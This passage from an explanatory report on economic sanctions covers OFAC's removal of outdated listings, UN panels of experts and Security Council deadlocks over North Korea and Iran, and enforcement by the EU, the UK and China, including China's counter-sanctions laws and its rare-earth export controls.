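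The first group included people who had died, ships that had gone for scrap, members of networks that no longer existed, and people listed more than ten years earlier whose entries had too little detail for screening. Reuters gave a breakdown of the second:

| Removed on 27 July 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| People who had died, and associated listings | 36 |
| Iraq-related entities first listed in 1991 or 1992 | 33 |
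| Defunct or outdated listings related to Colombian drug trafficking | 7 |
| Drug kingpins whose operations had been disrupted | 8 |

The Iraqi entities had stayed on the list for 23 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell. OFAC also added missing details to 22 entries in July and resolved 18 sets of duplicates.

The two rounds removed 160 entries, less than 1% of the total. The removals may save banks more work than that share suggests, because entries with few details cause the most false alarms. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* reports that businesses had complained of spending heavily on such low-risk matches instead of looking for sophisticated evasion. The 22 improved entries may also help, since adding a birth date can be as useful as removing a name.

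OFAC is still adding names much faster than this review removes them. During Operation Economic Outcast it listed about 85 Iran-related targets a month, enough to replace the 160 removed entries in under two months. A Treasury official told Reuters that the review would remove "bloat left over from previous administrations" and pointed to the 3,000 names added in 2024, under President Biden. But since February 2025 the Trump administration has listed more than 900 Iran-related targets a year, which is more than OFAC listed worldwide in 2017.

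The Treasury now says it will judge sanctions by their effect and not by the number of names, but its hundredth-day account of Economic Outcast gave prominence to the number of targets added. In May the department said it was also examining whole programmes that had "not delivered measurable outcomes". This more ambitious part of the current review could matter more than removing old entries, but doing it properly would require the kind of assessment that the 2021 review proposed.

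### Does the United States use sanctions too much?

Critics who say the United States overuses sanctions usually mean that sanctions will drive other countries away from the dollar, that they last too long, or that presidents impose them out of habit.

Treasury secretaries from both parties have worried about the dollar. Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's first Treasury secretary, said "we need to think about the long-term impact on the global currency". Jack Lew, who held the post under President Obama, warned against reaching for sanctions "too lightly". The 2021 review found that adversaries and some allies were already using the dollar less in cross-border payments, and that sanctions were only one cause. If enough trade moved to other currencies, fewer banks would fear losing their accounts in New York. A president who imposes sanctions benefits immediately, while any damage to the dollar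 builds up slowly and falls on later presidents.

So far the dollar has held up well. It was on one side of about 89% of foreign-exchange trades in April 2025, almost the same share as in 2001, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Its share of central banks' disclosed currency reserves has fallen from about 71% in 2000 to about 57% in 2025. But economists writing for the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that only about a quarter of the shift out of dollars had gone into Chinese yuan. The rest went mostly into currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, whose governments often join American sanctions.

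Gold buying is a better sign of worry about sanctions, because no foreign government can freeze bars in a central bank's own vault. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. Fear of inflation and a rising gold price may also have encouraged them, but the timing fits the freeze on Russia's reserves. This suggests that the main danger to the dollar comes from a few very large actions. A central bank in Asia has much more reason to worry that the United States and its allies froze another central bank's reserves than that OFAC might list another hundred money changers in Dubai, and shortening the list would not address that worry.

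Critics have a stronger case on how long sanctions last. The 33 Iraqi entities stayed on the list until 2026 because removing them took work, while leaving them there required no decision and did the government no harm. Treasury officials now agree in principle, telling Reuters that sanctions are not meant to be "a forever tool". Bessent said in Paris that their purpose was not to condemn anyone to "indefinite isolation", according to the Treasury's text of his speech.

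Syria shows that the United States can end even severe sanctions when it wants to. Washington lifted its broad sanctions on the country in 2025. On 24 August 2026 it removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as a government press release reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026) shows. On the same day it delisted Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the former al-Qaeda affiliate that had led the overthrow of President Assad in December 2024. OFAC then had to amend its regulations to remove a Syria licence that was no longer needed.

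But Syria received this relief because Assad's enemies had overthrown his government and Washington wanted the new one to succeed, not because Assad's government had changed its behaviour. Officials in other sanctioned countries would therefore learn little from Syria about which concessions would get them off the list. Rusal's removal in 2019 is a better example of concessions earning relief.

The complaint that presidents impose sanctions out of habit is harder to test. The 2021 review described sanctions as "a tool of first resort" since 2001, and they cost the government little. TFI's entire request for 2027 is less than 3% of the $8.9 billion that BNP Paribas paid in 2014. Banks, exporters and foreign civilians bear most of the cost, which does not appear in the federal budget. Presidents therefore have a reason to impose sanctions even when they expect little from them. But the alternatives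 are often a statement of protest or military force, and a sanction that achieves only a little may still be better than either.

Defenders also argue that the number of names exaggerates how often the United States starts a new sanctions programme. When OFAC lists an Iranian money changer, his partners can register new companies in Hong Kong. If he owns less than half of a company, the 50 percent rule does not cover it, so OFAC has to find and list it separately. Tankers also get their own entries, and one dispute can produce hundreds of names. The list grew fast after 2022 with few new programmes, which supports the argument. OFAC's shadow-banking notice of 23 November 2026 also fits this pattern.

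This is a fair answer to the charge that presidents keep finding new enemies, but it raises a problem of capacity. Someone can register a company in a few days for a few hundred dollars. To list it, OFAC needs an investigator with a security clearance and several rounds of review. OFAC had 49 investigators on staff at the start of fiscal 2020. Even if that number has since doubled, 3,000 new names a year means about 30 for each investigator, or one every 12 days. They manage by grouping many names into a single case, but they also have to choose between pursuing the newest front companies and checking whether the old ones still exist.

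## United Nations sanctions committees and panels of experts

OFAC can freeze a target's property once the responsible officials approve it. At the United Nations, any one of 15 governments can keep a name off a sanctions list, and the UN has no banks or police to enforce the lists its members agree on. But the UN can legally require every member state to freeze a person's money, in euros and yuan as well as dollars, which the Treasury can't do.

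### How the system makes decisions

Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order economic and other measures short of armed force. A Council resolution sets out what states must prohibit and what conduct can lead to a listing. A committee of all 15 Council members then chooses the targets and considers requests for exemptions. A government that wants someone listed sends the committee a statement of the case. If no member objects within a set time, often five or ten working days, the name goes on the list, and each state must freeze the target's assets under its own laws.

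Five Council members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China) are permanent and can veto resolutions. The other ten serve two-year terms. How easily a government can obstruct sanctions depends on the decision:

| Decision | What it requires | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start, change or end a sanctions programme | A resolution with nine votes and no veto | A permanent member |
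| Create a panel of experts or renew its mandate | A resolution with nine votes and no veto | A permanent member |
| Appoint the experts | Consensus | Any member |
| Appoint a committee's chair | Consensus | Any member |
| Add or remove a name | Consensus in the committee | Any member |

The Council began hiring outside investigators in the 1990s because diplomats in New York are badly placed to catch smugglers. In *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, Kapoor (2024) counted nine such groups in June 2024, serving ten of the 14 active committees. Most are panels of about four to eight specialists in subjects such as arms, shipping and finance. A panel costs roughly $1 million to $3 million a year, a tiny fraction of TFI's budget, and the Council usually renews each panel's mandate for a year at a time. According to a United Nations (2023) fact sheet, the experts are consultants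 without paid leave or medical insurance, and most work from home.

Panels inspect seized cargo, interview witnesses and ask governments, banks and companies for records, but they can't compel anyone to hand over documents. They have no common standard of proof. In 2006, a Council working group advised them to rely on authentic documents and their own observations where possible, and otherwise to look for several independent sources. Unlike OFAC, panels normally publish their evidence, because public exposure is the only penalty they can impose themselves.

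### Naming presidents in Angola

In 1993 the Security Council banned sales of arms and fuel to UNITA, an Angolan rebel army, and in 1998 it banned UNITA's diamond exports. The rebels kept fighting. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Angola committee, found that hardly anyone was enforcing the sanctions and proposed an investigation. The Council set up two panels and later merged them.

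In its March 2000 report, the panel accused two serving presidents, Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, of helping UNITA. Drawing partly on interviews with UNITA defectors, it explained how UNITA bought weapons. An arms exporter normally asks for an end-user certificate, in which a government confirms that the weapons are for its own forces. Togo supplied these certificates, brokers used them to buy weapons in Bulgaria, and UNITA paid in diamonds. The panel also criticised Belgium for lax controls on Antwerp's diamond market.

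Togo and Burkina Faso denied the accusations, and the Council never punished either president. But the Council set up another body to continue the investigation. The scandal also added to the pressure for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began in 2003. The war ended in 2002, soon after government troops killed UNITA's leader. Sanctions had probably made it harder for UNITA to resupply, though by then it was also losing on the battlefield. The panel became a model for later ones in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia.

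### Tracking North Korea's ships and money

The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test. It eventually had eight experts, including one from each permanent member. They tracked ships and payments much as the Treasury's analysts do, and checked seized weapons for serial numbers.

In July 2013, Panama stopped a North Korean freighter, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found two Cuban fighter jets and other weapons under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. Panel members inspected the cargo in Panama. They used the ship's papers to identify the company that ran the voyage, Ocean Maritime Management, and traced the payment for the ship's passage through the canal to a shipping agent in Singapore. The committee listed Ocean Maritime Management in July 2014. Within months, 13 of the 14 ships the company controlled had new owners and managers on paper, and most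 kept visiting foreign ports.

The panel also found that North Korean bankers were working abroad under cover, tankers were transferring oil at sea to evade import limits, and income from hacking was growing. Its last full report, in March 2024, described 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency businesses between 2017 and 2023, which had brought in about $3 billion.

Other governments often gave the panel little help. According to Kapoor, the panel reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to states had gone unanswered. Russia and China could also press for changes to reports that embarrassed them. In 2018 the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of getting the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations.

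Gregory Johnsen, a former member of the UN's Yemen panel, wrote in *Politico* in 2018 that he had lost his job because of Russia. In 2017, gunmen murdered two UN experts, Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, while they were investigating in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Even when panels work freely, states can ignore them. In May 2026 the Libya panel reported continuous violations of the arms embargo and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among those responsible, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Pakistan was then a member of the Security Council and therefore sat on the committee that receives the panel's reports.

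### Russia's veto and the eleven-state team

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. It also had a more immediate motive, since the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April. The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date and ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

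In October 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, lists them in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes how the team gathers information from its members' governments, private security companies and public sources.

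The team's first report, in May 2025, covered North Korean arms shipments to Russia, the subject that had probably led to the end of the panel's mandate. It said that North Korea had sent at least 100 ballistic missiles and up to nine million artillery shells and rockets in 2024. A second report that October covered hacking and North Korean computer workers who take jobs abroad under false names. It found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from the exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US government later raised the total for the year to more than $2 billion, as Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) notes.

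The eleven states don't have to negotiate their findings with Russia or China, and nobody can veto the team. But they are all American allies or close partners, so other governments can more easily dismiss their reports as one-sided. North Korea calls the team "illegal" and says it has nothing to do with the UN, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. The team also can't get anyone onto the UN list, which still requires Russian and Chinese consent, so its evidence is most useful to governments that impose their own sanctions.

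### Snapback on Iran

When diplomats negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, therefore reversed the usual vote:

1. A country that belongs to the deal tells the Council that it believes another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
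2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the *relief* from sanctions.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return automatically.

Under this procedure, sanctions return unless a resolution stops them, and the Western members can veto that resolution. Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to block the sanctions because restoring them does not require a resolution.

The United States tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

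France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still participants, began the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

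Russia and China refuse to recognise this. They say that the three European governments had no valid grounds to act, and that all UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the expiry applied only if nobody had triggered the snapback, so the second argument depends on the first. No court is likely to settle the dispute, but the Europeans have the better case on the wording, which requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. China's complaint is more about fairness, since it says Iran cut back its compliance only after the United States had abandoned the deal and denied Iran the economic benefits.

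The snapback's designers had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the people who were supposed to monitor them. The committee and the panel were formally restored, but members could appoint a chair and experts only by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts, but the Council never approved them, and the panel went a year without any members. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, the panel has a fixed term, but the committee does not. On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate ran out, Russia and China vetoed its renewal.

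The Russian ambassador said the resolution had no legal basis. The American representative replied that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions the possibility of an outside monitoring team like the one for North Korea. By 1 October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions on Iran, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

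The quarrel also disrupted UN sanctions unrelated to Iran. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees and working groups as a package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the Western members at first would not accept one without it, so no sanctions committee had a chair in the first half of 2026. This was the longest such gap since records began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The deadlock continued into August.

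Whichever country held the Council's presidency that month took over the urgent work, such as exemptions and proposed listings. Much of the committees' other work stopped, including briefings from their experts between reports. Colombia suggested appointing the chair of the Iran committee separately. Most members agreed, including the United States, Britain and France, but Russia and China were unwilling because the plan required that committee to meet.

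The snapback had legal force for governments that accepted it, and the EU restored its own sanctions on Iran within two days. But the UN measures had the least effect on Iran's dealings with China, which bought most of its oil, and Russia, one of its main military partners.

### Kadi and the ombudsperson

Someone on a UN list can't sue the Security Council because no court has jurisdiction over it. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the al-Qaeda committee listed in October 2001, instead sued the EU institutions that had frozen his funds to comply with the listing. The Swedish branch of al-Barakaat, the money-transfer network the United States had also sanctioned on weak evidence, brought a similar case.

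The EU's Court of Justice decided the two cases together in September 2008. The judges accepted that they could not review the Security Council's decision, but they could review the EU law that carried it out. They found that the EU had violated the plaintiffs' rights by freezing their property without telling them why or giving them a way to respond. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept his funds frozen. He sued again and won. In July 2013 the court held that at least one of the reasons had to rest on adequate evidence, and that none in Kadi's case did.

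After the rulings, the UN Charter still obliged European governments to freeze money that their own courts might order them to release. The rulings gave the Council a practical reason to treat the people it listed more fairly, because a listing that Europe could not enforce was much less effective.

In December 2009, the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments and questioning the petitioner, and then reports on whether a reasonable and credible basis for the listing exists today. Someone who dealt with al-Qaeda years ago can therefore get off the list by showing that they have cut those ties.

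Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name listed or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Like the snapback, this rule changes what happens when governments disagree. It has worked better, partly because a removal needs no further appointments or investigations. Most completed cases have ended in removal, including Kadi's in October 2012.

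The ombudsperson has no right to see classified evidence, though, and serves only people on the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Those on other UN lists must apply for removal through an administrative office called the focal point. The Council made that procedure more transparent in 2024, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions* reports, but removal still requires consensus in the committee.

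### How often UN sanctions work

The best data on the results are those behind *Targeted Sanctions*, the 2016 book by Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho. They come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a project of more than 50 scholars and officials that the Graduate Institute in Geneva hosted from 2009 to 2016. Its researchers studied every UN targeted sanctions programme from 1991 to 2014, 23 in all. Because the Council often changes its aims or measures during a conflict, they divided these programmes into 63 episodes, as the Graduate Institute describes. They judged each episode against up to three purposes:

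| Purpose | Meaning | Share of episodes in which sanctions were effective |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | Make the target change its behaviour | 10% |
| Constrain | Limit its access to money, arms or other things it needs | 27% |
| Signal | Show the target and others that it has broken an international norm | 27% |

The researchers scored how far the Council achieved each purpose and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted sanctions as effective only if both scores were high enough. A war that ended for other reasons would therefore not count as a success. Biersteker and Bergeijk argue that a sanction that fails to coerce may still be worthwhile if it weakens the target or allows more time for negotiations.

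That is a reasonable way to judge sanctions, but signalling is much harder to measure than the other two purposes. Researchers can observe whether a warring faction accepts a ceasefire, but they have to infer whether a sanction strengthened a norm. The rates also rest on few cases. If the Council had tried to coerce the target in all 63 episodes, 10% would be about six successes, and counting three more would raise the rate to 14%. UN sanctions also usually operate alongside diplomacy, peacekeepers or other countries' sanctions, so the score for their contribution depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

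The data stop in 2014, before the Council's toughest sanctions on North Korea and before Russia began closing panels. The Graduate Institute planned an update for 2025–26, according to its *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* page. If the newer figures show a decline, it will probably be largest for constraint, because states can't intercept shipments and payments that nobody has found.

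## Sanctions enforcement in the EU, the United Kingdom and China

Governments can still impose their own sanctions when the UN Security Council is deadlocked. The EU and the United Kingdom impose them on a large scale, usually alongside the United States. China has built its system since 2020, mainly to retaliate against governments that sanction Chinese companies.

| | EU | United Kingdom | China |
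|---|---|---|---|
| Who lists | The Council, by agreement of all 27 governments | The Foreign Secretary, or the Treasury for domestic terrorism cases | Mainly the commerce and foreign ministries |
| Evidence needed | A solid factual basis, which EU judges check | Reasonable grounds to suspect | The ministry's own judgement; the 2021 law allows no appeal |
| Who enforces | National authorities | Separate offices for money and trade; police and customs for crimes | Ministries, and courts through private lawsuits |
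| Staff | Spread across 27 governments | About 320 in three offices | No public figure |
| Highest fines for companies | At least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million for the most serious crimes | £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is larger (civil) | No fixed maximum in the main laws |
| Reach over foreigners | Business done in the EU, plus bans on dealing with certain foreign banks | Conduct with a link to the UK | Anyone who helps carry out sanctions against China |

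### Listing by unanimity in the EU

The EU's foreign policy chief or a member government proposes a name for the sanctions list, and diplomats from all the member states examine the evidence. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, must then agree unanimously. Whole packages of sanctions also require unanimity, as Bloomberg Government's *EU Proposes Russian Maritime Services Ban to Hit Oil Trade* (2026) notes.

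EU asset freezes on Russians expire every six months unless all member governments renew them, which gives each government regular chances to bargain. In June 2022 Hungary kept Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the list. In March 2025 it had several people removed, including a sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, before agreeing to a renewal. An OFAC listing, by contrast, stays in force until it is removed.

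In December 2025 the EU found a way around this problem for its largest frozen asset, the Russian central bank's reserves. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*, it immobilised them under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies. Article 122 needs only a qualified majority, so one government can no longer release about €210 billion by refusing to renew the freeze. The EU would struggle to use the article for ordinary listings, because it would have to explain how one person's assets threatened Europe's economy.

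### Annulments by EU judges

EU judges examine the facts more closely than American ones do. Since the *Kadi* rulings, the Council has had to support at least one of its reasons for sanctioning someone with adequate evidence. It relies heavily on press articles and other public sources, partly because governments don't want to show intelligence to a court.

In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled listings of Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, two shareholders in Russia's Alfa Group, because the Council had not adequately supported any of its reasons. Their money stayed frozen because the judgment covered only the period up to March 2023, when the Council had renewed both listings, and they had to challenge the later decisions separately. Judicial review in the EU is therefore stricter than in the United States, but it can take just as long to help the person who wins.

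### Enforcement by 27 governments

The EU has no equivalent of OFAC. Each member state's authorities investigate violations, as Global Sanctions' *EU Enforcement* explains, and some states divide the work among several agencies. In Germany, the central bank deals with frozen accounts, the export office deals with goods, and an office created in 2023 looks for hidden assets.

Penalties used to vary widely across the EU, and in a few member states violating sanctions was not a crime. A directive of April 2024 requires member states to make deliberate violations criminal. For serious violations worth at least €100,000, the maximum prison sentence must be at least five years. Governments may exempt violations worth less than €10,000. They have to criminalize careless violations only if the carelessness is serious and involves military or dual-use goods, so the directive is much narrower than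 OFAC's strict civil liability. Member states had until May 2025 to change their laws, and that July the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 that had not reported making all the required changes.

In March 2025 the Commission was considering centralising some sanctions tasks and cited an agency of the US Treasury as a model, according to Table.Media's *Sanctions* (2025). It was still coordinating national authorities in April 2026, when the responsible commissioner chaired a ninth high-level meeting at which governments compared their practices (Albuquerque (2026), in *Statement by Commissioner Albuquerque on the outcomes of the ninth high-level meeting*). The Commission can take a government to court for failing to apply EU law, but it can't fine a bank for a forbidden payment.

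The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt will bring the bloc closer to central enforcement. From 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 large or risky financial groups, including their sanctions controls. It will be able to penalise a bank for poor screening, but national authorities will still investigate individual sanctions violations.

### The EU's first bans on foreign banks

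The EU has long objected to American secondary sanctions and says its own rules bind only people and business within its jurisdiction. But it can forbid European companies to deal with a foreign bank, which has much the same effect as closing the bank's correspondent accounts in Europe. It first did this to Chinese banks in July 2025, choosing two small ones near the Russian border that it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions. The next package of sanctions banned transactions with five banks in Central Asia, according to *Sanctions 2026* (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026).

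China retaliated in August 2025 by forbidding Chinese organisations and individuals to deal with two small Lithuanian banks. Neither side had picked a bank that mattered much to the other's economy. Both showed that they could use this kind of ban without doing themselves much harm.

### Britain's sanctions office

The United Kingdom enforced EU sanctions until the end of 2020 and has run its own programmes since. The Foreign Office makes most listings. In 2022 Parliament let ministers copy a listing by the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia immediately and gave them 56 days, extendable once, to establish their own grounds. British judges have mostly supported the government. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the asset freeze on Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman and associate of Roman Abramovich, by four votes to one.

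The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which the British Treasury set up in 2016, issues licences and imposes civil fines. It started with 27 staff and had 40 by 2020–21, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament. After Russia invaded Ukraine, OFSI grew to about 100 people by December 2022 and about 150 by November 2024, when its managers gave evidence to Parliament (Clifford Chance, *Evidence given at Treasury Select Committee highlights current challenges*, 2024). The Foreign Office's sanctions team grew even faster, from just over 20 posts in 2020 to more than 130.

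Until the law changed in June 2022, OFSI could fine a company only if the company knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking sanctions. It now has to show only that a violation probably happened, which brings British civil liability close to the American standard.

OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million in August 2026. Most of the violations dated from February to November 2022, when so many new Russian listings arrived that the bank fell behind in checking its screening alerts. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) blamed faulty systems and human error. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Citi Fine Warns Firms To Stress-Test Sanctions Controls* concluded that the office would punish serious violations even if they were unintentional.

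### Many cases, few fines

Large fines are still rare in Britain. In the year to April 2025, OFSI recorded 394 suspected violations and closed 214 cases. Two of those ended in fines, of £15,000 and £465,000, and 23 in warning letters. In half of the closed cases OFSI found no violation or nothing it needed to record, which suggests that many banks report out of caution. It closed another 76 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, either because the case was too minor to pursue or because there was too little evidence.

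The *Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation Strategy 2026-29* (2026) claims that OFSI has imposed more than £22 million in penalties since 2021. That total probably includes a fine of about £20.5 million imposed on Standard Chartered in early 2020, because most of the fines OFSI has announced since then are far smaller. OFAC imposed $266 million in penalties in 2025 alone, mostly in one case.

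OFSI's director, Giles Thomson, announced changes in January 2026 to speed up cases and raise fines (Thomson (2026), in *New and updated enforcement framework*). A company can now get up to 30% off its fine for disclosing a violation and cooperating, up to 20% for giving a full account early, and 20% for settling. The government plans to double the maximum fine to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is larger, but this needs new legislation. For a forbidden payment of £10 million, the maximum would rise from £5 million to £10 million.

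OFSI also aims to take no more than six months on half of the licensing cases it closes, a useful target that OFAC could copy. One weakness is that the target excludes applications OFSI never closes.

A separate Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation has dealt with civil violations involving goods and services since October 2024. It has about 40 staff, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). RPC's *Trade Sanctions Developments* reports that the office took no enforcement action in 2025–26. It passed 40 cases to the tax and customs authority because they might involve violations that predated the office's powers. A new enforcement office can evidently take years to produce results, even in a country with experienced officials and cooperative banks.

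### Ownership and control

British sanctions also cover companies that a listed person controls without owning them. OFAC's 50 percent rule counts only ownership. The EU considers both ownership and control, and its ownership threshold is the same as the American one.

| A company that is not itself listed | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed person owns exactly 50% | Blocked | Frozen | Not frozen on ownership alone |
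| Two listed people own 25% each | Blocked | Frozen | Not frozen on ownership alone |
| A listed person owns 45% and can appoint most of the board | Not blocked automatically | Normally frozen | Frozen |
| A listed person owns nothing but could get the company to follow orders | Not blocked automatically | Normally frozen | Frozen |

Under the British test, a listed person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could get their way in most cases or in significant respects if they chose to, even if they have never given an order. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) calls this "hypothetical control". A listed owner therefore can't end their control just by giving up a few shares.

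The test is hard to apply because a bank has to guess what would happen if someone gave an order they haven't given. In 2023 a Court of Appeal judge suggested that President Putin might control every company in Russia in this sense, but later rulings rejected such a broad reading. When OFSI asked companies about the test in 2026, the 42 respondents said it was hardest to apply to state-linked Russian companies, people with political connections, and trusts. O'Kane (2026) adds in *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* that they found it costly to make these judgements with limited information.

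The UK government intends to keep the control test largely as it is. As of August 2026, it was still considering whether to adopt an ownership threshold of "50% or more" and add sanctioned owners' stakes together, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). These changes would bring more companies under sanctions but spare international banks one set of calculations.

Britain claims less power over foreigners than the United States does. Its rules apply to British people and companies everywhere, and to others only if the case has some link to the UK, which can be small. According to Mondaq's *UK Government's Strategic Approach to Sanctions Enforcement*, Apple Distribution International, an Irish company, agreed in March 2026 to pay £390,000 because in 2022 it had told a British bank to send money to a company with a sanctioned Russian owner. If it had used a bank in Dublin, OFSI would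 probably have had no case, though EU rules might still have applied.

### China's laws against foreign sanctions

China used to punish foreign companies informally, for example by delaying their goods at customs. It now has a set of laws for the purpose, which Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) dates as follows:

- **The unreliable entity list.** The Commerce Ministry can bar a foreign company on this list from trading with China or investing there. China created the list in 2020 but named nobody until February 2023.
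- **Blocking rules (January 2021).** The Commerce Ministry can forbid people in China to obey a particular foreign sanction. A Chinese company that loses money because someone obeyed it anyway can sue.
- **The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021).** The government can freeze the assets of people who help make or carry out sanctions against China, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese people to deal with them. It can also target their relatives.
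- **Further regulations (March 2025 and April 2026).** These add penalties such as bans on transferring data, and a procedure for declaring that a foreign government has overstepped its jurisdiction.

The first companies on the unreliable entity list were Lockheed Martin and a missile-making unit of Raytheon, which had sold arms to Taiwan. The ban was largely symbolic, since neither sold much to China. China had more leverage over Illumina, an American company that had many Chinese customers for its gene-sequencing machines. In March 2025 the ministry barred it from exporting the machines to China.

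China's Commerce Ministry first used the blocking rules on 2 May 2026, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. It prohibited anyone in China from carrying out US sanctions against five Chinese oil refineries that OFAC had put on the SDN list. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reports that China used its new April regulations the same month to forbid cooperation with an EU subsidy investigation into a Chinese company.

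Under the May order, a large Chinese bank breaks Chinese law if it closes a refinery's account because of the American listing. But if it keeps the account, it could lose its own accounts in New York, which is why China's big state banks have usually obeyed US sanctions. A bank may try to avoid both outcomes by finding a commercial reason to drop the refinery. A similar EU ban did not stop most large European banks from leaving Iran in 2018.

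China may have more success than the EU did, because it controls its largest banks and can instruct them privately. Companies also face a growing risk of private lawsuits. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) notes that several Chinese courts have accepted claims this year from Chinese companies against foreign business partners.

### Rare earths as leverage

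China's most effective response to American pressure has been to restrict mineral exports rather than to use financial measures. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks several carmakers had run short, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

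In October 2025 China went further and claimed control over some goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule that had cut Huawei off from its chipmaker. China suspended the new controls in November, under the same truce that suspended the BIS ownership rule.

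China has more power over goods than payments because foreign companies often need Chinese goods but seldom need yuan. A carmaker without magnets has to stop its production line. A Brazilian bank that loses access to yuan can still make nearly all its payments, including many for trade with China, because much of that trade is in dollars. The Chinese government also limits how much money people can move into and out of the country, so foreigners are wary of holding large sums in yuan.

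Withholding goods has drawbacks as a sanction. A halt in magnet exports hurts factories and their customers, whereas blocking an account can target a single general or bank. Such restrictions on goods also encourage buyers to find other suppliers. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China before Chinese shipments stopped during a dispute in 2010. It then invested in an Australian mine and cut that share to roughly 60%, but China still supplied most of its rare earths more than a decade later.

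### How far CIPS changes this

The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China launched in 2015, clears yuan payments between banks much as CHIPS clears dollars in New York. These payments bypass New York, so OFAC can't freeze them.

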